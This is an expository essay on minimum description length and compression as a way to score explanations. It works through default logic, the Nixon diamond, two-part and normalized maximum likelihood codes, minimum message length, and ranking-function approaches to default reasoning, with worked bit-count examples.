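# Description length and compression as a measure of how good an explanation is

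## Why rival explanations need a common measure

Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in an agreed code. Several fields use it to grade explanations, on the idea that a good explanation shortens the description of the facts by more bits than the explanation itself takes to write out. Statisticians call this approach minimum description length, or MDL. In the theory of computation it appears as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has proposed a version called surprise accounting for explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does.

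When two explanations fit the same facts, we need some way to choose between them. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, counts this choice among the most important problems of statistical inference. Fit cannot settle it, because an explanation with enough adjustable parts will fit any facts.

In practice, scientists rely on judgement. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn held that no criteria dictate each individual's choice, and that the collective judgement of trained scientists is the best standard there is. He listed qualities that scientists value in a theory (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity, fruitfulness), but people learn what those words mean from different examples. *Thomas Kuhn's Theory of Rationality* explains that two scientists who share the whole list may therefore still apply it differently.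 A rule that gave the same result whoever applied it would be useful, and formal logic seems a natural place to look for one, since the validity of a proof does not depend on who checks it.

### Default logic and its extensions

In deductive logic, a new premise never removes an old conclusion, but in everyday reasoning it can. If we know that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, and we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) proposed a formal system for such cases, based on default rules, which hold unless other information contradicts them.

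A default has three parts. The prerequisite is what one must already believe (Tweety is a bird). The justification is what must be consistent with one's beliefs (Tweety flies). The conclusion is what one may then believe (Tweety flies). In the most common kind, which Reiter called normal, the justification and the conclusion are the same sentence, as they are here. A default theory consists of a set of defaults, D, and a set of hard facts, W.

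An extension is one consistent set of conclusions that the theory permits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines it in stages, starting with W as stage zero. Each later stage contains everything that follows deductively from the stage before, plus the conclusion of every default whose prerequisite is in the stage before and whose justification the finished extension does not contradict. This definition is circular because which defaults apply depends on the finished extension. In effect, one guesses a set of beliefs, runs the construction on it and checks whether it produces the same set.

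Some theories have no extension, such as a theory whose only rule concludes "not P" if P is consistent with one's beliefs. Others have exactly one extension, and many have several.

### The Nixon diamond

The standard example of several extensions has two default rules, that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not. Quakers belong to a Christian movement with a tradition of opposing war. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so the rules lead to opposite conclusions about whether he was a pacifist. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980) told an early version about a man called John in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, but the puzzle became known as the Nixon diamond.

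Doerpmund (2013), in *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning*, writes the Nixon example as a default theory. W holds the facts that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, and D holds two normal defaults, that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not. If we guess that Nixon is a pacifist, the Quaker rule's prerequisite is met and the guess doesn't contradict its justification, so the rule adds "Nixon is a pacifist". The Republican rule's prerequisite is also met, but the guess contradicts its justification, so it adds nothing. The construction gives back the guess, which is therefore an extension. The opposite guess is also an extension, by the same reasoning with the two rules swapped.

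No other guess works. If the guess doesn't include an answer about whether Nixon is a pacifist, both rules apply and each adds one. If it includes both answers, it contradicts both rules' justifications, so neither rule applies and the result contains only the original facts.

The theory thus has two extensions, one for each answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no "logical grounds to prefer either conclusion". One of the two usual responses is credulous reasoning, which accepts whatever appears in at least one extension. Doerpmund objects that this lets people pick the extension that contains what they wanted to infer, so the conclusion depends on who is choosing, which a logic was supposed to prevent.

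A sceptical reasoner accepts only what appears in every extension, and so draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. That seems right for Nixon, but in other cases the same rule blocks reasonable conclusions. Doerpmund takes an example from the computer scientist David Poole, in which every kind of bird is exceptional in some way. Emus do not fly, for instance, and hummingbirds are tiny. For each kind, there is a default reason to think that Tweety does not belong to it. But Tweety must belong to some kind, so the theory has one extension for each kind, and in one of them Tweety is an emu. The sceptic can therefore no longer conclude that Tweety flies, which is the inference the logic was built to allow. Likewise, a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner yields a million extensions, so the sceptic cannot conclude that any particular ticket will lose.

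### Priorities added by hand

Sometimes one extension is plainly wrong. If Tweety is a penguin, the rules "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" produce two extensions, and everyone prefers the one in which Tweety does not fly. That preference follows the principle of specificity, which gives priority to the rule about the narrower class, but Reiter's logic does not include this principle.

Reiter and Criscuolo handled conflicts between default rules by rewriting the rules. For instance, they gave the rule that birds fly a longer justification, so that it applies only if "Tweety flies and is not a penguin" is consistent with what one believes. Theories with such rules may have no extension, that is, no acceptable set of conclusions. Each new default can also interact with the old ones, so someone has to check them all again. Reiter and Criscuolo imagined a program that would look for conflicts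 and ask the user which answer they wanted.

The form of the rules does not determine which conclusion to draw, so choosing one requires other information. Reiter and Criscuolo compare the Quaker case with another in which full-time students are typically not employed, adults typically are, and John is an adult full-time student. The two pairs of rules have the same form, yet most people would assume that John the student has no job and would assume nothing about whether John the Quaker Republican is a pacifist.

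Other researchers built the preference into their formal systems. In *On the Comparison of Theories*, Poole (1985) treated defaults as hypotheses in a scientific theory and preferred the most specific explanation when two answers competed. *On Specificity in Default Logic* lists six proposals from 1985 to 1994 that rank predicates, formulae or rules by priority. None of these methods resolves the Nixon diamond unless someone supplies a ranking, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subclass of the other. Conflicts between defaults also arise in reasoning about time. One example is the Yale shooting problem, part of the criticism by Hanks and McDermott that Mott reviews in *Default non-monotonic logic*.

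Even when rules are fully ranked, people can disagree about which conclusions to draw. Suppose A is given and there are three default rules, from weakest to strongest: A suggests B, A suggests not-C, and B suggests C. A reasoner who always applies the strongest rule available starts with not-C, because B has not yet been derived, and ends with B and not-C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Brewka and Eiter argue for B and C instead, while Delgrande and Schaub think the rules are incoherent.

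Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, in *A Clash of Intuitions*, found the same sort of disagreement among systems for reasoning about classes and subclasses, all of which they judged equally sound. In one of their examples, Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant; elephants are grey, but royal elephants are not. In another, George is both a chaplain and a marine; men drink beer, but chaplains do not. The two examples have the same structure, yet people are fairly sure that Clyde is not grey and much less sure whether George drinks beer. Touretzky and colleagues suggest that, in George's case, we also need to know the rate at which marines drink beer, to compare with the rate at which chaplains abstain.

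That requires a number, and default logic had left such numbers out on purpose. Reiter and Criscuolo distinguish "most birds fly", which describes a normal bird, from "most voters prefer Carter", which is only a count and gives no reason to assume anything about a particular voter. Using frequencies to settle conflicts between defaults loses some of that distinction, but it provides a scale for measuring how much rival answers differ.

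### Bits, codes and probabilities

Suppose a weather station sends one report a day. Half the days are sunny, a quarter are cloudy, an eighth are rainy and an eighth are snowy. The station writes sun as 0, cloud as 10, rain as 110 and snow as 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver needs no separators between reports. For example, 010110 can only mean sun, cloud, rain.

The code length of a report is the number of binary digits, or bits, in its codeword. Here each length equals log2(1/p), where p is the probability of the report, so less likely reports have longer codewords. A probability of 1/2 gives one bit, 1/4 gives two, and 1/8 gives three. The average is 1.75 bits a day, compared with 2 bits for a code that uses two digits for every report.

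The match between code lengths and probabilities is general. A codeword of L binary digits uses up every string that begins with it, which is a fraction 2^(−L) of all longer binary strings. If no codeword begins another, these fractions do not overlap, so they add up to at most 1 and can be treated as probabilities. Conversely, given any probabilities, one can build a code whose lengths are log2(1/p), rounded up to whole digits. If one encodes a long series of reports as a single message, the rounding adds less than one bit in total. Codes and probability distributions therefore correspond to each other. The station's two-digit code, for example, corresponds to the distribution in which all four kinds of weather are equally likely.

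If the reports follow a certain distribution, the code that matches it has the shortest average length. The two-digit code is longer by an average of a quarter of a bit a day. Using a code does not require believing that chance produced the data. For example, a code built for coin tosses can encode the digits of pi, although it saves no bits.

In the lottery example, "Ticket 4711 wins" has a probability of one in a million and takes about 20 bits to encode, while "Ticket 4711 loses" takes about 0.0000014 bits. The sceptical reasoner could assert neither sentence and the credulous reasoner could assert both, but the sentences' code lengths differ by nearly 20 bits.

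The code has to be fixed before the data arrive, because afterwards anybody can invent a code that represents the data as the single digit 1. With a code fixed in advance, fewer than one in 2^k of the binary strings of a given length can shrink by more than k bits. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on a run of fair coin tosses is therefore below one in a million, whatever the code, so a saving of that size is good evidence that the data have some structure.

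### Four tests for a score

A proposed score for explanations may be precise and still be useless. Four tests help to tell.

The score should measure fit and complexity in the same unit. If it reports them separately, somebody must decide how much extra complexity a better fit is worth, and the verdict again depends on who decides. Kuhn's list has this weakness because it assigns no relative weights to accuracy and simplicity. MDL adds the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis to the number needed to describe the data with its help, and Grünwald presents the sum as a trade-off between complexity and fit.

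A common measure should also give the same result when the notation changes. Some early programs resolved conflicts by preferring the shortest chain of links in a diagram. Reiter and Criscuolo showed how this method fails by replacing "Republicans are typically not pacifists" with two statements, that Republicans are typically hawks and that no hawk is a pacifist. The chain from John to "not a pacifist" is now one link longer, so the method classifies him as a pacifist, although we have learned nothing new about him. Code lengths can have the same problem because they also depend on the language used.

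People must be able to compute the score, or at least approximate it. Default logic does poorly here because applying a rule requires checking that its justification is consistent with everything else, and no procedure can do that in every case for first-order logic. Reiter and Criscuolo proposed a limited search as likely to work. Kolmogorov complexity has a similar defect, since no program can find the shortest program for every string.

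Finally, the score should favour explanations that are good on other grounds, for example because they predict new observations or are faithful, meaning they match what the explained system actually does. Without such a check, "the shortest explanation is the best" would be true by definition and therefore uninformative. The penguin example shows the same check on a small scale. People knew that Tweety the penguin does not fly before there were any formal accounts of specificity, and they judged those accounts by whether they gave the same answer.

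## Charging for a hypothesis and for the data it leaves unexplained

The number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the model one uses. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing the model that makes this number smallest, which settles both how many parameters the model has and what values they take. This first version of MDL uses a two-part code, a message that states a hypothesis H and then the data D with the help of H. One picks the hypothesis that minimises

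L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the first part in bits and L(D | H) is the length of the second.

### What sender and receiver agree on

Grünwald explains the formula with a sender and a receiver who meet before there are any data. They agree on which data sets are possible, on a list of hypotheses with a codeword for each, and on a code for the data under each hypothesis. After they part, the sender observes the data, and the receiver can learn about them only from the sender's message. The formula counts the bits needed to convey what the sender finds out after the meeting, but not what the two had already agreed on.

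A hypothesis H that assigns probabilities to data sets largely determines the code for the data D, which uses log2(1/P(D | H)) bits. Grünwald argues that no other code makes sense, because any other code would match a different distribution, and data from that distribution would then count in favour of H. A physical law assigns probabilities once we add an assumption about measurement errors. For a curve through measured points, with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, the code length for the data is a constant plus a multiple of the sum of squared errors, which ordinary curve fitting minimises.

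Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a bent coin, 900 of them heads. An empty hypothesis, on which both outcomes are equally likely, takes no bits to state and leaves one bit per toss, so the message is 1,000 bits long. At the other extreme is a lookup table that lists every outcome in order. Given the table, the data take no further bits. But there are 2^1000 possible tables, and nobody knew in advance which one the sender would need, so naming the right one takes 1,000 bits. The table fits the data perfectly but doesn't shorten the message, because it only moves the data into the part that states the hypothesis.

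Now suppose the hypothesis is that each toss gives a one with probability 0.9. Each one then takes log2(1/0.9), or 0.152 bits, and each zero takes log2(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits. The 900 ones take 137 bits and the 100 zeros take 332, for a total of 469. The sender must also state the number 0.9, which takes roughly 5 bits, so the whole message is about 474 bits, less than half the length of either of the other two. If 500 of the tosses had been ones, stating the bias would have taken the same 5 bits and saved none, so the empty hypothesis would have given a shorter message.

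### The price of a parameter

The 5-bit figure depends on how precisely the sender states the bias. Suppose the two parties divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal slices and allow only the slice midpoints as values.

| Values allowed | Bits for the bias | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 573.5 | 574.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 483.8 | 486.8 |
| 32 | 5 | 469.7 | 474.7 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 469.0 | 479.0 |

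With few values the nearest one fits badly, and with many the sender pays for digits that hardly improve the fit. (Sixteen values would do slightly better than 32 here, because one of the midpoints happens to lie at 0.906, but the parties cannot know that when they meet.)

The best precision follows from a short calculation. Let f be the fraction of ones among n tosses. If the sender states a value q instead of f, the data cost rises by about n(q − f)²/(2f(1 − f) ln 2) bits, so that in the example an error of 0.01 costs about 0.8 bits. Halving the spacing between allowed values always adds one bit to the first part of the message, while it cuts the average rounding loss to a quarter. The two effects balance when the spacing is about √(12f(1 − f)/n). The spacing is thus a multiple of 1/√n, the number of allowed values grows as √n, and naming one of them takes log2 √n bits plus a constant.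 That is

(1/2) log2 n + constant,

and for n = 1,000 the first term is 4.98. Put another way, four times as much data halves the sampling error in f, which makes one more binary digit worth sending.

Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, optimised parameter precision this way. According to *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* (1999), the best spacing for well-behaved models is inversely proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring parameter values. For a coin's probability of heads, this puts the allowed values closer together near 0 and 1 than in the middle.

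A model with k parameters therefore needs about (k/2) log2 n bits on top of those that encode the data at the best-fitting values. In the same year as Rissanen's first paper, the statistician Gideon Schwarz derived this sum from Bayesian statistics, and it became known as the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. He averaged the probability of the data over all values of the parameter. The data have an appreciable probability only for values within about 1/√n of the best one, so the average is smaller than the maximum by a factor of about √n, and the logarithm of that factor is again (1/2) log2 n.

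We can now test whether each toss depends on the previous one by comparing total description lengths. A model in which the chance of a one depends on the previous toss has two parameters and takes about 5 more bits to describe. If the tosses are independent, the second parameter shortens the encoded data by only 0.7 bits on average, so the total gets longer. If the zeros cluster, so that half of them are followed by another zero, the second parameter shortens the encoded data from 469 bits to about 379, which is far more than the 5 bits it adds.

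The sender must also use bits to specify which variables a formula uses. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, consider an analyst who wants to predict a quantity from some of m candidate variables. The sender can first send how many variables the formula uses, which takes log2(m + 1) bits, and then which ones. For 3 variables out of 100, the two steps together take about 24 bits, not counting the coefficients. A lucky fit found by searching through many variables therefore shortens the total message only if it saves more bits on the data than it takes to specify the variables.

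BIC penalizes a model for the number of its parameters, regardless of what they do. Grünwald gives an example from psychophysics, where two formulas relate the physical intensity of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Stevens's formula is a power law and Fechner's is a logarithm, and each has two free parameters, so BIC gives them the same penalty. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula, with noise, and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens's formula fitted better in 67% of the trials, even though Fechner's had generated the data. Stevens's formula can fit more patterns, so its penalty should be larger. Another problem is that BIC's penalty of (1/2) log2 n per parameter is much too large when the number of parameters approaches the number of observations. Roos writes in *Minimum Description Length Principle* that modern MDL goes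 well beyond the BIC formula.

### Coding the data without naming a hypothesis

The more serious problem with two-part codes is that L(H) depends on which code the sender and receiver choose for the hypotheses. At their meeting, they could have given the value 0.9 a codeword of one bit or of forty. Grünwald reports that for many kinds of model, if one of the hypotheses generates the data, two-part MDL will almost certainly select it once there are enough data, whichever code was fixed. But the amount of data needed depends on the code, and with small samples different codes can lead to different hypotheses.

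Later versions of MDL avoid this by giving one code to the whole model, which is a family of hypotheses such as all possible biases of a coin. Ideally, this code would encode every data set as briefly as the hypothesis in the family that fits it best, but that is impossible because the probabilities behind a code can add up to at most 1. For two tosses, the bias that best fits each sequence gives probability 1 to 11 (with a bias of 1), 1 to 00 (with a bias of 0), and 1/4 each to 10 and 01. These four probabilities add up to 2.5.

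The remedy is to divide each of them by their sum. The four sequences then get probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which define the normalized maximum likelihood code, or NML. In general,

P_NML(x) = P(x | best fit to x) / (sum over all data sets y of P(y | best fit to y)).

The regret of a code on a data set is the number of extra bits it takes compared with the member of the family that fits best in hindsight. For NML the regret is the same on every data set. It equals the logarithm of the sum, which is log2 2.5, or 1.32 bits, for two tosses. The NML probabilities add up to 1, so any other distribution must give some sequence a lower probability than NML does, and its regret on that sequence is higher. NML therefore has the smallest possible worst-case regret, which is why statisticians call it minimax.

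The logarithm of the sum is the model's parametric complexity, which is added to the length of the message. For 1,000 tosses the sum is about 40 and its logarithm is 5.3 bits, which brings the message for the bent coin to 474.3 bits. Grünwald interprets the sum as roughly the number of hypotheses in the family that one could tell apart with that much data, so a thousand tosses can distinguish about 40 biases. A model such as Stevens's, which can fit many patterns, contains more distinguishable hypotheses than its parameter count suggests.

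Calculating this number doesn't require codewords for particular biases. The number also stays the same if we describe the coin by its odds instead of its probability, because the definition uses only the best fit to each data set. To that extent, NML removes the dependence on notation that spoiled the counting of links in the Nixon diamond.

### Predicting each item from the ones before

Another method gives nearly the same code length without summing over all possible data sets. Rissanen (1984), in *Universal Coding, Information, Prediction, and Estimation*, connected codes of this kind with prediction, and the statistician Philip Dawid developed a related approach in the same year under the name "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". The probability of a whole sequence is the probability of its first item, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking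 logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the code length of the sequence is the total of log2(1/p) bits for each item, where p is the probability given to that item after seeing those before it.

For the coin, the frequency of ones so far doesn't work as the probability that the next toss is a one. If the first toss is a one, the rule gives a zero no chance, and the first zero costs infinitely many bits. Laplace's rule avoids this by starting the counts of ones and zeros at 1 instead of 0. The probability of a one is then 1/2 for the first toss, 2/3 after a single one, and 3/4 after a second. For the 1,000 tosses with 900 ones, the total cost is 474.4 bits, regardless of the order of the tosses.

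The sender never states the bias, because the receiver can compute every prediction from the tosses already decoded. The message still includes the 5 bits, because the early predictions are based on too few tosses to estimate the bias well. The method resembles cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. The prequential version uses each item as a test exactly once and predicts it only from earlier data, so fitting the earlier data closely does not by itself improve a flexible model's score.

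The code length also depends on the choice of starting rule. If all 1,000 tosses had been ones, Laplace's rule would have needed 10 bits and NML 5.3. A rule that starts as if it had already seen half a one and half a zero would have needed 5.8 bits, and Grünwald shows that for the coin this version becomes practically indistinguishable from NML as the data grow.

### What the analyst still chooses

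None of these codes determines which family of hypotheses to use. One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 digits that repeats 0001. If the family contains only biased coins, the best one gives a one with probability 1/4 and needs about 8,100 bits. If the family also contains models in which each digit depends on the three before it, little more than 100 bits are enough. Under the coin model, most of the sequence is noise. Grünwald concludes that one can never rule out a different model under which seemingly noisy data compress well. Allowing every computer program as a hypothesis leads to Kolmogorov complexity.

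The analyst also decides how to divide a large family into smaller models. People who study sequences usually treat biased coins as the simple case and dependence on the previous item as the more complex one, but they could equally start with a model in which a one follows a one as often as a zero follows a zero. That model also has one parameter, and with small samples it can lead to different conclusions. Grünwald accepts that this choice is arbitrary, but replies that every method that selects models and parameters together has the same problem.

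When the list of models is infinite, the sender must use bits to name one of them, which makes the code two-part again. Otherwise one could put each hypothesis into a model of its own. Each of these models would have a parametric complexity of zero, and the hypothesis that reproduced the data exactly would win because naming it would take no bits, just as the lookup table would win if its bits weren't counted. A common code for whole numbers uses 2 log2 k + 1 bits for model number k, which puts models late in the list at a slight disadvantage.

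The sum in NML can be infinite even for a familiar model. If the data come from a normal distribution with an unknown average, each doubling of the range in which the average may lie adds one bit to the code length, so an unlimited range makes the code length infinite. Restricting the range would keep it finite, but Grünwald and Roos object that it is unclear where to put the boundaries. They instead use a luckiness function, which gives more weight to some parameter values than to others, so that the code is short if one is lucky and the data favour those values. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (2024) describes restricting the range as a special case in which the weight is one inside the boundaries and zero outside.

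The weights bring back some of the subjectivity that NML had removed. *Normalized Maximum Likelihood with Luckiness for Multivariate Normal Distributions* (2017) equates them with the analyst's subjective view of the true distribution and counts only constant weights as fully objective. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (2020) points out that if the resulting penalty is used to measure a model's complexity, the measure varies with the weights the user picks. Grünwald and Roos recommend letting the first few observations set the weights, which at least means the analyst doesn't choose them directly. Analysts therefore have much less freedom in choosing a code than they did in 1978, but for many everyday models they still have some.

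### Wallace's prior and Rissanen's data

Chris Wallace and David Boulton proposed a very similar method, minimum message length (MML), in 1968, ten years before Rissanen. It too selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest two-part message. But Wallace was willing to start from a prior, a probability for each hypothesis that expresses what one believes before seeing the data. Wallace (1996) states in *False Oracles and SMML Estimators* that the method is Bayesian. MML codes minimise the average message length, weighted by the prior, whereas NML minimises the worst-case regret and needs no prior.

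The difference can matter when data are scarce. Suppose a coin gives 18 heads in 20 tosses. The fair-coin hypothesis takes 20 bits, and the bent-coin hypothesis takes about 9.4 for the data and 2.2 for the bias, so the bent-coin description is much shorter. But if the coin came from a mint and we believe that only one coin in a thousand is bent, specifying that this one is bent takes another 10 bits. The total rises to about 21.5, and the fair-coin description is now shorter. With 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, the same 10 bits would not change the result, because using the bias shortens the description of the data by more than 500 bits.

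Wallace and Rissanen also disagreed about whether a message should include a hypothesis at all. A two-part code reserves a message for every pairing of a hypothesis with a data set, but the sender uses only the shortest one for each data set, so a one-part code can always be shorter. Wallace and Dowe (1999) replied to Rissanen that their code is redundant as an encoding of the data alone because it also conveys estimates of the unknown parameters, which one cannot deduce from the data. Grünwald gives an example where including a single hypothesis is an advantage. Biologists who reconstruct the ancestry of species want one family tree, and a weighted mixture of many trees is almost impossible to interpret. For anyone who wants an explanation that people can read, this seems a good reason to accept the few extra bits. NML ranks whole models, and one must pick a hypothesis from the winning model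 in a separate step.

Rissanen thought the use of a prior came from a deeper mistake, the assumption that some true distribution generated the data. In his foreword to Grünwald's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007), he says that the objective is "simply to find a good explanation of data". He treats models as languages for describing useful properties of the data, and noise as whatever a given model leaves undescribed. This matters in practice because people often use models they know to be false, such as spam filters that treat the words of a message as unrelated. A strict Bayesian would have to put a prior on a set of such hypotheses while being certain that all of them are wrong. MDL uses probabilities only to get short codes, so it makes sense under MDL to use a false model that compresses well.

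Rissanen's followers still care whether MDL would find a true distribution if there were one. Grünwald treats this as a sanity check, reasoning that a method that fails even in that ideal case should not be trusted in harder ones.

### Simplicity as a strategy

Critics have objected that MDL rests on an unproved belief that the world is simple. Grünwald quotes one of them, G. Webb, who asked, "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Grünwald answers that MDL involves no such belief. In the propositions attached to his 1998 thesis, *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Reasoning under Uncertainty*, he writes that Occam's razor is a methodology, not a statement about how the world is, so it can be clever or stupid but not true or false.

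He supports this with a case in which every simple hypothesis is wrong. The data follow an exponential curve, with noise, over a limited range, and the hypotheses are polynomials. No polynomial equals the exponential function, but one of high enough degree comes as close to it as one likes over that range. With few data points, MDL selects a polynomial of low degree. As more data arrive, it selects higher degrees, which approach the true curve. Choosing the best-fitting polynomial of any degree from the start would instead give a curve that passes through every point but may predict the next one very badly.

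It is also easier to notice the error that comes from choosing too small a family of hypotheses than the error that comes from choosing one that is too large. If the family is too small, the best hypothesis's average error on the data we have is a fair guide to its error on new data. If the family is too large, its error on the data we have is close to zero and is no guide to its error on new data. So even someone who is sure that the truth is complicated has a reason to start with simple models. Grünwald and Roos make the same distinction between using a simple model and believing it when they discuss luckiness functions. One can give a model with few variables a high weight in the hope that it will already predict reasonably well, whereas a Bayesian who gives it a high prior thinks it likely.

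This answers the charge as the critics put it, but whether a strategy is clever depends on how well it works. The mathematical guarantees for MDL mostly assume that the hypotheses include the true distribution or can approximate it ever more closely. Grünwald and John Langford constructed classification problems in which neither assumption holds and MDL keeps choosing an overly complex model no matter how much data it gets. Grünwald finds this "a bit ironic", since Rissanen designed MDL not to depend on any hypothesis being true.

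## Conflicting default rules scored in bits

A default rule can serve as a code. Using the rule "birds fly", a sender can describe many birds by listing only those that do not fly, and the receiver assumes the rest do. A rule with fewer exceptions needs a shorter list, so we can compare rival sets of rules by how many bits they need to describe the same facts.

### Penguins as exceptions

Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver which of 1,000 birds fly, and both already have a list of the birds and their species. Fifty of the birds do not fly, including all 48 penguins on the list. If "birds fly" is the only rule, the sender has to pick out 50 birds from 1,000. There are about 10^85 ways to do that, and naming one of them takes 282 bits. If the sender adds the rule "penguins do not fly", only 2 exceptions remain among the other 952 birds, and naming them takes 19 bits.

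The rules and counts also take bits. With either set of rules, the sender must state how many exceptions to "birds fly" there are, which takes about 10 bits. With the second set, the sender needs another 6.6 bits to identify which species has its own rule, assuming there are 100 species, and 5.6 bits to state how many penguins break that rule. The totals are about 292 bits with one rule and 41 with two.

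The priority of the more specific rule follows from these totals. If "birds fly" took priority for penguins, all 48 would return to the list of exceptions, and the second rule would save no bits. The message is short only if the narrower rule takes priority, which Reiter and Criscuolo had to specify by hand. The narrower rule's prediction is also shorter to encode for a new penguin. After 48 flightless penguins, Laplace's rule of succession gives "does not fly" a probability of 49/50, so encoding it takes 0.03 bits, while encoding "flies" takes 5.6.

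Giving a narrower class its own rule doesn't always shorten the message. Suppose 100 of the birds are red and 5 of those do not fly, the same proportion as among all the birds. A separate count for red birds would save about 2 bits on the exceptions but take about 13 bits to state. The shorter message leaves it out, and the receiver still assumes that red birds fly.

This depends on the receiver knowing which birds are penguins. Otherwise the sender must first identify the 48 penguins, which takes 274 bits. Adding the 19 bits for the other two exceptions gives 293 bits, more than the 282 needed to list every flightless bird without mentioning penguins. So the word "penguin" shortens the message only if the sender and receiver already share it, or if it also helps to describe other things, such as what the birds eat and whether they swim.

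### Two frequencies for one Nixon

Specificity doesn't help with Nixon, so we need frequencies for both of his groups. Suppose that 90% of Quakers are pacifists and 80% of Republicans are not. If we know only that someone is a Quaker, encoding "pacifist" takes 0.15 bits and "not a pacifist" takes 3.3. If we know only that someone is a Republican, "pacifist" takes 2.3 bits and "not a pacifist" takes 0.3. Adding the lengths for each outcome gives about 2.5 bits for a pacifist Nixon and 3.6 for a non-pacifist one, but these totals encode the same fact twice and ignore how common pacifists are in general.

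The two frequencies are compatible with any answer. Imagine 1,000 Quakers and 1,000 Republicans, with 20 people in both groups. All 20 could be pacifists, if 880 of the other Quakers and 180 of the other Republicans are too. Or none of the 20 could be, if 900 of the other Quakers and 200 of the other Republicans are. In both cases, 90% of the Quakers and 20% of the Republicans are pacifists.

Data on Quaker Republicans would resolve the conflict. If 15 of the 20 were pacifists, then under Laplace's rule, encoding "pacifist" for the next one would take 0.46 bits and encoding "not a pacifist" would take 1.87. Quaker Republicans would then be a narrower class with its own count, like penguins.

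Without such data we need a further assumption, such as that being a Quaker and being a Republican are independent among pacifists, and also among non-pacifists. Grosof (2013), in *Non-Monotonicity in Probabilistic Reasoning*, treats this kind of conditional independence as a default in its own right. The answer still depends on a third frequency, the share of pacifists in the population, which neither rule supplies. The chance that Nixon is a pacifist is 90% if a fifth of the population are pacifists, 69% if half are, and 20% if nine tenths are.

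Another assumption is the principle of maximum entropy, due to E. T. Jaynes. Many distributions match the known frequencies, and the principle selects the one with the highest entropy, which is the average length of a message in the best code for that distribution. Using only our two frequencies, it gives a probability of about 0.69 that Nixon is a pacifist, so "pacifist" takes 0.54 bits and "not a pacifist" takes 1.69. Grünwald shows that this choice minimizes the worst-case average code length. That is a good reason to use it for coding, but it isn't evidence about whether Quaker Republicans are pacifists. He warns that basing other predictions on probabilities that express ignorance is risky.

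Scoring in bits thus leaves the original tie unbroken until someone adds data or an assumption. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, did not consider the tie a fault, because they found it hard to imagine what else a logic could conclude.

### Degrees of surprise

Other researchers put numbers on defaults without counting anything. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced ranking functions, which give every possible situation a whole number for how surprising it would be, with 0 for the most normal ones. A statement has the rank of the least surprising situation in which it is true, and a person believes a statement if its negation has a rank above 0. *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1996) derives ranks from probabilities by writing each probability as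 a power of a very small number ε and keeping only the exponent. If ε is 1/1,000, each unit of rank is roughly 10 bits of code length.

Such coarse units don't let us believe both that each lottery ticket will lose and that some ticket will win. If each ticket's winning had rank 1, "some ticket wins" would also have rank 1, and we would believe that no ticket wins. The ranks must therefore be 0, so we, like the sceptical reasoner, cannot conclude that a particular ticket will lose. Goldszmidt and Pearl accept this because everyday chains of reasoning are short.

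Pearl's System Z computes ranks from the rules alone. Suppose there are four rules: birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. System Z first finds the rules that some situation can exemplify without breaking any other rule. An ordinary flying bird with wings exemplifies both bird rules this way, so they go on level 0. No penguin can do the same for either penguin rule, because a penguin that follows both is a bird that does not fly, which breaks "birds fly". Setting the level-0 rules aside removes this conflict, so the penguin rules go on level 1.

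A situation that breaks no rule has rank 0. Any other situation has a rank one above the level of the highest rule it breaks. A penguin that does not fly therefore has rank 1 and one that flies has rank 2, so System Z correctly favors the more specific rule without using frequencies. But it cannot conclude that penguins have wings. A flightless penguin has rank 1 whether or not it has wings, because lacking wings only breaks another level 0 rule.

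Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl solve this in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* by adding penalties. They require each rule to hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε, take the distribution with the highest entropy, and let ε shrink towards zero. The rank of a situation is the sum of the penalties of the rules it breaks. A rule's penalty is one more than the lowest rank of any situation that exemplifies it. For the bird rules that rank is 0, so each has a penalty of 1. A penguin that exemplifies either penguin rule must break another rule with a penalty of at least 1, so the penguin rules have a penalty of 2 each. A flightless penguin has rank 1 with wings and rank 2 without them, which gives the conclusion that penguins have wings.

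This is close to a message that gets longer with each exception it lists. The conclusions also depend on how the rules are worded. Suppose pumps normally work and valves normally work, and we learn that at least one of the two has failed. With two separate rules, the conclusion is that only one has failed, because a double failure violates both rules. If a single rule states that both normally work, every remaining possibility violates it, so nothing follows about whether one or both failed. Goldszmidt and colleagues note that ordinary logic treats the two versions as equivalent, but suggest that the difference could help distinguish independent properties from related ones.

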